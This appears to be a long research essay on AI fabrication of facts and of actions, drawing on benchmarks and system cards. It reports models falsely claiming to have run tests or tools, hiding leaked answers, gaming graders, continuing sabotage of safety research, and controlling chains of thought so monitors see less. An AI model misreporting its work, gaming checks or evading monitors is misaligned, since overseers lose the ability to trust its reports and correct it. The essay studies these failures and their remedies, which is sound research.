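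The models initially gave honest answers 27% of the time on average. The researchers then trained them on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, such as a car-repair assistant admitting that its instructions told it to play down brake failures. None of the training examples came from the five settings. Average honesty rose to 52%, and to 65% with an added prompt asking for complete honesty. The training supplied no relevant facts, so the gain is further evidence that the models already had the truth available. The training worked worst on the model with a hidden goal, which was honest 36% of the time after training and 10% of the time with prompting alone.

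Each model also judged its own statements. The score is the chance that the model rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Simply asking the model scored 0.82 on average, and honesty training raised that to 0.88. Reading truth directly from the model's activations, a more elaborate method, did worse.

Quoting the transcript back to the model and asking whether it contained false statements worked better than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. Schwartz tried a follow-up question with ChatGPT, as Transluce's testers did with o3, and both received reassurance. Somebody who wants to know whether an agent ran its tests may do better to paste the report into a new conversation, along with the log if there is one, and ask about it there.

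An admission in the same conversation isn't strong evidence either. The researchers had the password-protected Claude write the user's next message after it had solved a problem. That message pointed out the error in 77% of the wrong solutions, but it also found fault with 40% of the correct ones. A model that readily admits mistakes will sometimes admit to ones it didn't make, so there is reason for caution when an agent apologises for a test run after a user complains.

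None of the five settings involves a citation or a tool result, so the numbers don't carry over to either kind of fabrication, but the method does, at least for actions. One could show an agent's log to the same model in a neutral setting and ask whether any tests ran. If none did and the model reliably says so, then it could read the evidence, and ignorance doesn't explain a report that claims the opposite. With an invented court case, there is no correct citation to give, so removing the pressure can only lead the model to say "I don't know". GPT-5-mini's answers suggest that some models will say that if the instructions don't reward a guess.

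## Does training for reasoning raise or lower fabrication?

Learned misreporting should grow with more reinforcement learning, at least where graders don't check reports, while guessing should decline where reasoning can find the answer. There is evidence for both a rise and a fall in fabrication, and much of the conflict comes from studies that change several things at once. Some compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, while others vary how long a finished model reasons before answering. In many of them, the model also attempts a different number of questions, which can raise the number of errors even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

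### PersonQA and the number of attempts

PersonQA is OpenAI's own test of facts about people. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions and o4-mini to 48%. The rates for the older reasoning models o1 and o3-mini were 16% and 14.8%. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do poorly because smaller models know less about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and so more accurate claims as well as more false ones, but said more research was needed to understand the cause.

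For example, suppose someone asks two models for the year of 100 court rulings. Both have learned 50 of the rulings well enough to be right 90% of the time, and their best guesses on the other 50 are right 20% of the time. The first model answers only the 50 it has learned and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. The second answers all 100 and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. The second model has higher accuracy but makes nine times as many errors, even though both have the same knowledge. The share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it attempts multiplied by the share of its attempts that are wrong, which is 50% × 10% = 5% for the first model and 100% × 45% = 45% for the second.

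The same sum can be done for PersonQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns assume that OpenAI's rates are shares of all the questions, which fits its figures, since the right and wrong rates never add up to more than 100%. For every 100 questions, o3 answered about 29 more than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. So about 41% of the extra answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. This would be expected if o3 knew roughly what o1 knew and had started answering harder questions as well. But the same totals could also result if o3 had improved on some questions and got worse on others.

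Differences in willingness to answer can be this large. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated at a rate of 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out the training as a cause, though. A grader that gives no credit for "I don't know" could have made o3 more willing to answer.

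### Inventing a tool that isn't there

PersonQA is about facts. The closest equivalent for actions comes from *The Reasoning Trap*, in which Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training makes models invent tools. They chose 296 tools, had ChatGPT write requests that only the right tool could satisfy, and then withheld that tool. In one setting the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The only honest reply was that it couldn't help.

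Before any training for reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, fabricated both an action and its result. Asked to use a tool to look up the Blue Elephant restaurant, it claimed to have done so and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks that require tool calls. They also compared other models with their reasoning versions, including models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) and one family whose reasoning the user can switch on and off.

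| Comparison | No tools: before → after | Irrelevant tool: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on tool tasks | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct and reasoning versions | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, instruct and reasoning versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
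| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

The fabrication rate went up in every pair. Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised it. The model trained on tool tasks followed instructions about as well as before, so the training had not simply damaged it.

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, the researchers repeated the tool training with the same data and reward but didn't require the model to write out its reasoning. The rate with no tools then rose only from 34.8% to 41.4%. They conclude that the reasoning step is more closely tied to the rise than reinforcement learning in general. But the run without reasoning also learned much less of the training task, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the run with reasoning. A model that has learned less of the task may also have picked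 up less of any tendency to fabricate that comes with it. The comparison would be more convincing if both runs had reached the same score.

The percentages, including the trained model's 90.2%, also cover more than fabricated actions. The judge, another language model, counted a reply as a hallucination if it tried to call the missing tool or answered the question directly, even if it never claimed that a tool had returned anything. A harness would normally reject a call to a missing tool, and the model could then report the error.

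How the researchers rewarded the model may matter most. Every training task could be solved with the supplied tools, so calling a tool was always reasonable and declining never earned a reward. This kind of training gives a model no incentive to learn when to stop.

### What training pays for "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this explanation by changing what the training rewarded. They trained four small models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Afterwards, the models refused between 0% and 16% of unanswerable questions on three tests.

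Next they replaced a tenth of the training problems with versions that o3-mini had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the missing number. In the original, the numbers start at 1. Without that detail, the model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on the mixture worked out that many sets would fit and replied that it didn't know.

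In the mixed training, a correct answer scored 1 point, as did "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, and everything else scored 0. Suppose the model estimates a probability q that a problem is unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it were answerable. Answering then scores (1 − q) × p on average and "I don't know" scores q, so declining scores higher when q is greater than p/(1 + p). If p is 0.7, the model should decline when q is above about 41%. In the ordinary training, every problem is answerable, so q is always zero and declining never scores higher than answering.

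The change raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rates on the three tests from between 2% and 9% to between 85% and 99%. Its accuracy on one standard set of mathematics problems stayed at 72%, and on an easier set it fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse. Yin and colleagues saw a larger drop in performance when they trained their tool-calling model to prefer honest replies. Its rate of invented tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

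So reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce refusals, at least in three of these four models. The models learned to spot defective questions, and the factual test they improved on also consists of questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. When a problem had an answer but was too hard for the model, however, "I don't know" still earned nothing, so the training rewarded guessing. A question about a real court ruling that the model doesn't remember is like those problems.

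Other studies also find that reasoning models are worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with the chat models they were built from, and found both worse at declining to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes a similar gap to the reasoning training. The models it tested wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and rewarding efficient reasoning improved their abstention. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it. This fits the scoring explanation well, since it suggests that the training failed to encourage the models to report what they had already detected.

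### Letting the same model think for longer

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned about three sets of factual questions, without letting them search. Each model's weights stayed the same, so any difference in its answers must come from the reasoning itself.

More reasoning rarely improved accuracy. With more reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much but got almost the same share of answers right. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that is free to download. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Grok-3 mini's error rate fell by 4.4 points, but it declined to answer 93% of the questions it no longer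 got wrong. For gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini, the change in errors came mostly from a change in how willing the model was to answer.

The transcripts suggest how reasoning can make a model more likely to guess. In one, gpt-oss-20b tries to recall when a computer scientist received an honour. With little reasoning it gives up, but with more it begins with "maybe in 2005", mentions a CV and a list on a website that it cannot open, and ends up fairly sure of 2005, which is wrong. Fabrication can therefore begin in the chain of thought, as small invented checks, before the model gives a false answer.

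Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why longer reasoning can't supply missing facts. A model that only consults itself cannot end up with more information about the answer than its weights already hold. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model has I units of information about the right one, then

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m

For a birthday the model has never seen, I is zero and m is 365, so it will fail to give the right date at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, and a blind guess would be wrong about 99.7% of the time. The model can still avoid giving a false date by abstaining, which the formula counts as a failure.

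When GPT-5 mini was given harder questions and could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and errors rose by over ten percentage points.

That distinction matters for invented test runs. If an agent can discover from its log that no tests ran, longer reasoning should help it, as search helped GPT-5 mini. Agents in Kaynar and colleagues' sandbox did fabricate less when they wrote out their reasoning first. But when Qwen3-8B had only an irrelevant tool, which was listed in its context, switching reasoning on raised its rate of invented or misused tools from 36.2% to 56.8%. So a model may not use evidence even when it is available.

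Several newer tests found little effect either way:

- *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a world that the researchers define, put GPT-5.5's hallucination rate at 4.8% with reasoning switched off and 4.8% at its high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% to 8.1% at its maximum, with most of the rise in questions about cause and effect.
- *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that did not exist. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt made more difference.
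- *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about invented terms and things, found that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but that giving them a larger reasoning budget does not raise the rate further. With gpt-oss-20b it was lower at medium effort than at low.

The PhantomBench result points towards training rather than time spent thinking as the cause, although gpt-oss-20b often ran out of room before finishing its longer answers, which makes the comparison less clear. In the same test, reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether a thing existed, but much more likely to invent something when asked what it meant or where it was.

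### Fewer errors in later models

Fabrication did not keep rising in reasoning models after o3. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, mostly by abstaining. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Astra also made fewer false reports about its work. Since OpenAI trains all these models by reinforcement learning, the rise in fabrication from o1 to o3 can't be an unavoidable result of that training.

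OpenAI adds that Astra's factual gains were especially large at very low latency and reasoning settings. Longer reasoning can't explain a gain that is largest when the model reasons least. The improvement must have come mostly from training, either because Astra learned more facts or because it got better at recognising what it doesn't know. The gain may also be larger at those settings because there were more errors left to remove. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ranged from the pretraining data mix to grading in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say which of these changes, if any, made the model more factually accurate.

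How developers combine training methods also seems to matter. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, describes a comparison of 12 pairs of models before and after reasoning training. In all four pairs where developers used both example solutions and reinforcement learning, results improved on two tests of factual knowledge. In the three pairs where they used reinforcement learning alone, results got worse on one of those tests, TriviaQA. The systems also differed in their data and rewards, so the comparison can't show that the example solutions helped.

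### The comparison that would tell

Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a study in which one specified change, with everything else held equal, made a model better at reasoning but less reliable on facts. They found none that met their standard, and they say this leaves the trade-off unresolved rather than disproved.

The evidence so far suggests that the rise in fabrication in 2025 more likely came from how developers rewarded reasoning models than from reasoning training itself. Shi and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning but restored most refusals by changing a tenth of the problems and the reward attached to them. The two versions of o3-mini suggest the same for actions, because only the version that learned to cheat made more false claims about tools. The strongest evidence against this reading is a run by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning without written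 reasoning did much less harm under the same reward.

The survey proposes an experiment that could settle part of this. Researchers would start several training runs from the same copy of a model, with the same data, computing budget and test questions, and randomly assign different rewards. They would repeat each run to allow for chance, then count false answers, useful answers and unnecessary refusals. To also test whether fabrication comes from reasoning training or from the reward, they should train the model to write out its reasoning in half the runs and compare the two halves at equal levels of skill, which Yin and colleagues could not do. If reasoning training itself causes fabrication, the reasoning runs will fabricate more under every reward. If the reward causes it, the difference should largely vanish in the runs that give credit for "I could not do this".

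To show whether reasoning training raises or lowers fabrication, a test would have to include both a court case that the model can't look up and a test suite that the harness has cancelled. Researchers have usually measured only one of these, so if a model began to invent fewer cases but more test runs, it could appear to improve in one study and get worse in another.

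## Do the same remedies work on both, and do they last?

We can learn whether invented cases and invented test runs share a cause only from remedies that change the model. Software that checks the finished text is still worth examining, because people can install it without waiting for a better model.

### Looking a claim up

The simplest remedy for invented cases is to look up each citation's volume and page in a database of court decisions to check that the case exists. This would have caught *Varghese* in seconds, but not the invented quotation from the real *Tseng* decision. In LawDistrict's analysis of court filings, just over half of the errors were citations to cases that do not exist, so even a perfect lookup would have missed nearly half. Software that also compared each quotation with the text of the opinion would have caught another fifth. Most of the remaining errors misrepresented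 real cases, and someone has to read the case to find them.

A similar check works on tool names. A harness has a complete list of the tools it offers, so any tool not on the list is certainly invented, and the harness can reject the call. This is more reliable than looking up a court case, because a case database may lack an obscure but real ruling. But the check only works when the model makes a call. When o3 claimed to have run SymPy on a laptop, it made no call, so there was no tool name to check.

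The harness can issue signed receipts for checking claimed actions. Each time it runs a command, it computes a short code from the command, the result and a secret key that the model never sees. The model has to attach that code to any claim about the run, and a checking program with the key recomputes it. An agent that never ran the tests on the law firm's deadline program would have to guess the code, and a guess at a 128-bit code has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. An ordinary log offers less protection when text passes between agents, because a model can write a fake log entry. A receipt would stay valid when a subagent passed its findings to another agent, and an invented finding would have no valid receipt.

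Receipts fail much as case lookups do. Claude's false claim of "verified end-to-end" followed real offline checks, each of which would have had a valid receipt. A program would still have to decide whether "end-to-end" describes what those checks covered. Claude's claim that a change was "verified by tonight's run", made after it had edited the code, is easier to catch. The harness can include a fingerprint of the code in each receipt, so a receipt for an older version won't match. But the damaged network address and the revenue total that an agent added up from half the rows would also have valid receipts. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had the same problem with incomplete data.

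| Remedy | Fabricated citations | Fabricated actions | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case lookup | Yes | No | A real case that doesn't support the point |
| List of tools | No | Only calls to tools that don't exist | A claim with no call behind it |
| Signed receipts | No, though they would expose a false claim to have looked a case up | Yes | A real run that the model describes too generously |
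| Penalty for wrong answers | Yes | Only if the grader reads the log | Whatever the grader doesn't check |
| Separate honest account | If the model registers that it is inventing | If the model registers that it is inventing | Faults the model doesn't notice |

### Changing what training rewards

The last two remedies in the table change the model itself.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, but the developer must still decide how large it should be. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, show that this choice can change which model scores higher. On AA-Omniscience, a set of questions that the model had to answer without searching, Opus 5 was right 11% more often than Opus 4.8 but also wrong 6% more often. If those are percentage points, Opus 5 attempted 17 more of every 100 questions, with 11 more right and 6 more wrong. Anthropic's summary score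 deducts one point for each wrong answer, so Opus 5 gained 5 points. With a deduction of three points, which suits a user who wants answers only at 75% confidence or more, it would have lost 7. The two models would tie at a deduction of about 1.8 points.

A lawyer who can be fined for a single invented case would probably want the heavier deduction, while someone looking for ideas to check might prefer Opus 5 as it is. So a developer can train a model to improve on a sensible score and still release one that invents more.

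In 2025 OpenAI tried another reward, for what it called confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it did what it was supposed to do. A grader rewards that account only for honesty, and the account does not change the reward for the answer.

Suppose the agent can't start the law firm's test suite and the grader reads only the agent's final report. As before, a false "all 48 tests passed" earns 1 point and an honest "I could not run it" earns 0.2. An honest account earns 1 more point. A dishonest account earns that point only if the account's grader misses the lie. That grader catches a share c of lies.

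| Final report | Separate account | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1.2 |
| False | Honest | 2 |
| False | False | 2 − c |

The model earns more points by confessing honestly as long as the grader catches any lies at all. But it also earns 0.8 points more by making the false report and then admitting it, so confessions of this design reveal false reports without reducing the reward for them. If a developer deducted d points from the answer whenever the model confessed, a false report with an honest confession would earn 2 − d, and the model would score higher by not confessing whenever d was greater than c. Confessions are therefore more useful for finding careless graders, or for warning a user, than for punishing the model.

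This method isn't specific to actions, so a model could also admit to inventing a court case, provided it internally registers the invention. Anthropic found some sign of this in Opus 5, using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short English descriptions. One recurring theme was the model internally representing facts as fabrications while it was inventing them. But Anthropic's monitors had already flagged the transcripts it studied as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model, so they don't show how often a model that invents a citation also represents it as invented.

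In a test from the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether models disclosed seeing leaked answers depended heavily on how they were asked. Anthropic had Claude models solve problems using internal company data, with permissions loose enough for the answers to leak, and looked only at runs in which the model had seen a leaked answer. In the vast majority of cases, the models admitted this when a follow-up message asked about it. Only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 volunteered it, and Mythos 5 left it out of about a quarter of its reports even when instructed to report leaks. When the instructions described using leaked answers as cheating, every model mentioned the leak less often in its final explanation.

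This suggests that asking a model a separate question gets more honest answers than telling it to be honest in its report, and that a neutral question works better than an accusing one. Every run in the test contained a real leak, so we can't tell from it whether the models would also admit to things they hadn't done. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes made such false admissions, finding fault with its own correct solutions.

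### From GPT-5.6 Sol to the GPT-6 models

Few published experiments apply one of these remedies and measure both kinds of fabrication. The nearest substitute is to compare successive models from the same developer, although the developer has usually tried several remedies between versions.

OpenAI ran two tests of false reporting on GPT-6 Astra. In the first, it used coding tasks chosen because they tempt a model to mislead, and counted final reports in which the model misdescribed its actions, tools or checks. In the second, it gave the model a task that normally needs a web search, with the search tool unavailable, and counted final messages that didn't acknowledge the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to admit the missing search tool ten times as often.

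Later in September OpenAI updated both tests and added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Older model | Newer model | Misrepresented coding work | Didn't admit the missing search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (original tests) | 4 times as often in the older model | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol (updated tests) | nearly 8 times | nearly 16 times |
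| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna (updated tests) | more than 3 times | nearly 3 times |

The direction is the same in every row, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But ratios don't show how common the behaviour is, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. The tests had also changed, so the larger ratios in the second row don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. When OpenAI updated another test, which measures attempts to get around a safety reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. OpenAI also ran these tests without the standing instructions against deception that its own products include, so false reports should be less common for users than in the tests.

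The improvement was smaller in a simulation of ordinary work by OpenAI's staff. GPT-6 Sol redid 50,319 internal coding tasks, and OpenAI's monitor raised low-severity flags on 14.80% of them, against 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a reduction of about a quarter across all kinds of low-severity flag, compared with the eightfold difference on tasks chosen to provoke false reports. Flags for ignoring instructions, concealing uncertainty and deceiving the user fell the most.

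Factual errors fell in OpenAI's models too. The company's launch post for Astra gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for the magazine Fortune. Copies up to 3:11 p.m. on launch day had these rates, but a copy from 5:20 p.m. had 2% and 9.4%. The change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 2.9 times Astra's to 4.7 times. OpenAI had restored the original numbers by the following evening.

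OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That may well explain the difference, but Astra's whole rate is only a few percentage points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the Astra card gives barely any detail about the hallucination test and leaves out the number of questions. With 200 questions, 4.2% is about eight errors and 2% is four, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. With 5,000 questions, the difference would be 210 errors against 100, which chance could not plausibly explain.

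Both kinds of fabrication therefore seem to have fallen from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, which fits the one-failure view. The drop is also consistent with the other views, because OpenAI changed many parts of its training at once. For example, OpenAI says it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, which could reduce false reports without making the model any better at recognising which facts it doesn't know.

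### From Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5

Anthropic distinguishes factual hallucinations from situational ones. Factual hallucinations are errors about the world, including fabricated citations, and Anthropic considers them a problem of calibrating knowledge. Situational hallucinations are errors about the model's own circumstances, such as behaving as though a tool were connected when none is, and Anthropic considers them a problem of self-awareness. If the two have different causes, their rates should sometimes move in opposite directions.

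The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, shows worse results on both factual and situational tests rather than a tradeoff between them. Mythos 5 gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of four factual tests, did worse on situational tests, and was slightly less honest in its reports on coding work.

The situational tests had 500 prompts each. In the first, a user asked the model to run code, read a file, run a command or query a database when it had no tools. Anthropic counted a failure if the model made up output and led the user to believe a tool had produced it. In the second, the prompt mentioned something that wasn't there, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation, and the honest response was to ask for it.

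| Model | Honest about the missing tool | Honest about the missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 invented tool output on about 65 of the 500 prompts and Opus 4.8 on about 25, a gap too large to be chance. Anthropic explains both this and the factual results by saying that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. That made it right more often on knowledge questions but also made it fabricate more when something was missing. This is the strongest support for the one-failure view in any of these comparisons, because the developer itself attributes both kinds of fabrication to a single tendency.

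The table also contains evidence against a single tendency to fill gaps, which should have affected both columns. Mythos Preview was the least honest of the four models about missing tools but the most honest about missing references. Opus 4.8 was six points more honest than Opus 4.7 about missing tools, with almost no change on references.

The honesty of code summaries followed another pattern. Anthropic took records of coding sessions from earlier training runs in which the model had misled the user in its final summary. Each record contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or features the model never built. Anthropic put these records in a new model's context and asked for a summary, sometimes adding that the work looked great. The new model failed the evaluation if it didn't mention the failures.

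Earlier Claude models failed more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than all the others. Digital Applied (2026), a company that published its own reading of the card, puts the dishonest-summary rate at 4.6% for Mythos 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5 reported failures far more honestly than most of its predecessors, but on missing tools it was about level with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

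The two tests may measure different skills, which would explain this difference. In the summary test, the test failures are in the model's context and it only has to mention them. In the missing-tool test, the model isn't told that a tool is missing and has to notice this itself. Training a model to report failures in its log might do little to make it notice that it has no log. Both tests concern what the model says about its work, so dividing fabrications into invented facts and invented actions seems too coarse for judging remedies.

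The records in the summary test are shorter than the ones where Anthropic has seen similar failures in real use, and they came from other models. Anthropic chose the missing-tool prompts because Opus 4.6 had hallucinated on them, so Opus 4.6 was bound to score badly. Suppose a model fabricates on a random 30% of prompts each time it runs. If someone reruns the model on only the prompts it failed, the rate will fall from 100% to 30%, even though the model hasn't changed. Comparisons between the four models in the table are fairer, because Anthropic used none of them to choose the prompts.

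### Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

The two kinds of fabrication diverge most clearly in Opus 5, which made more factual errors than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience but was more open about its own conduct.

The evidence for its openness comes from an automated audit. Anthropic had investigator models probe Opus 5 in about 3,200 sessions, based on some 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios, and a judge model scored the transcripts. Opus 5 scored much better than the earlier models in three categories. It deceived users less, left out fewer important facts, and more often disclosed when it had worked badly or lazily. It sometimes confessed to problems too dramatically. Its score for misrepresenting files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages got slightly worse, but the change was within noise.

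This result is weaker evidence for two classes than it looks. The audit's largest gains were in admitting to things the model had done, and a model can get better at that while inventing as many test runs as before. Anthropic also used its own Mythos 5 as the judge. Judges from the same family may favour Claude models, and a later one, Mythos 5.1, showed a modest bias towards them when grading.

The old behaviour had not gone away by the last phase of Opus 5's training. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from that phase. The clearest worrying pattern was a confident final answer that the model's reasoning didn't support, sometimes with descriptions of checks that weren't in that reasoning. On one cube-folding puzzle, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the typical answer was B and that it would go with B. It then told the user that only one option kept the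 diagonals consistent along the shared edges, as though it had compared them.

The review also found some cases where the model fabricated execution output, file contents or citations for work it hadn't done. Anthropic lists these together, which is understandable. In the cube puzzle, the guess at the answer resembles an invented birthday, and the description of the comparison resembles an invented test run. A penalty for wrong answers would have discouraged the guess, but it would not have discouraged the description of the comparison if B happened to be right.

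Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were also mixed. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than Mythos 5, but it did no better on AA-Omniscience, where it declined to answer only 2% of the time. On the MASK benchmark, it stood by its own stated belief under pressure 85% of the time, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5.

| Newer model | Compared with | Factual errors | Reports on its own work |
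|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer | Fewer false reports |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | More on three of four tests | More invented tool output; slightly less honest code summaries |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | More | More open about its faults |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | No improvement | Fewer false claims of completion |

The first two rows are consistent with a single failure, and the other two with separate failures. Two tendencies could explain all four. One is a model's readiness to answer when the honest response is to decline, which would lead it to invent both facts and tool output. The other is how carefully it reports what its log contains, which developers could improve while the model went on guessing at facts. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a handful of comparisons in which the developer chose the tests, ran them and published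 the results.

Experiments that changed one thing are better evidence, though none covers both kinds of fabrication. Training by Shi and colleagues, and separately by Wang and colleagues, also made models more honest on questions unlike the training examples, but neither team measured whether the models claimed to have run tests they hadn't.

### Whether the gains last

A case lookup or a receipt works for as long as it stays installed, whichever model is used. Gains from training have been less stable. The rate of deception OpenAI measured in its models rose from gpt-5-thinking to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2, although its tests also changed. In handling missing tools, Mythos 5 lost all the improvement Opus 4.8 had made over Opus 4.7.

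The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw a similar swing when it gave Claude models records in which they had already begun to sabotage safety research and had them continue. In results that Anthropic published, a model's written reasoning disagreed with what it then did or told the user in 5.4% of cases for Opus 4.8, 15.6% for Mythos 5 and 1.6% for Opus 5. The setting is far from an ordinary test run, but the developer didn't do the testing itself.

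Monitoring may also become less dependable. Much of the evidence that models knowingly misreport comes from reading their chains of thought, which works only if a model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI tested how well its models could control their chains of thought when told to, for example by thinking about something unrelated to the question. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, GPT-6 Sol 23.2% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could therefore raise fewer flags on a newer model that misreports just as often. Tests that compare the final report with the log don't have this problem.

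The graders used in training also become less reliable over time. When Anthropic audited the computer-use tasks on which it had trained Mythos 5.1, about half either rewarded some form of cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic had previously checked the tasks only with older models, which couldn't find the openings. It has removed the faulty tasks until it can repair them. A grader that catches every false report from one model may miss some from the next, so developers have to retest their graders whenever the models improve.
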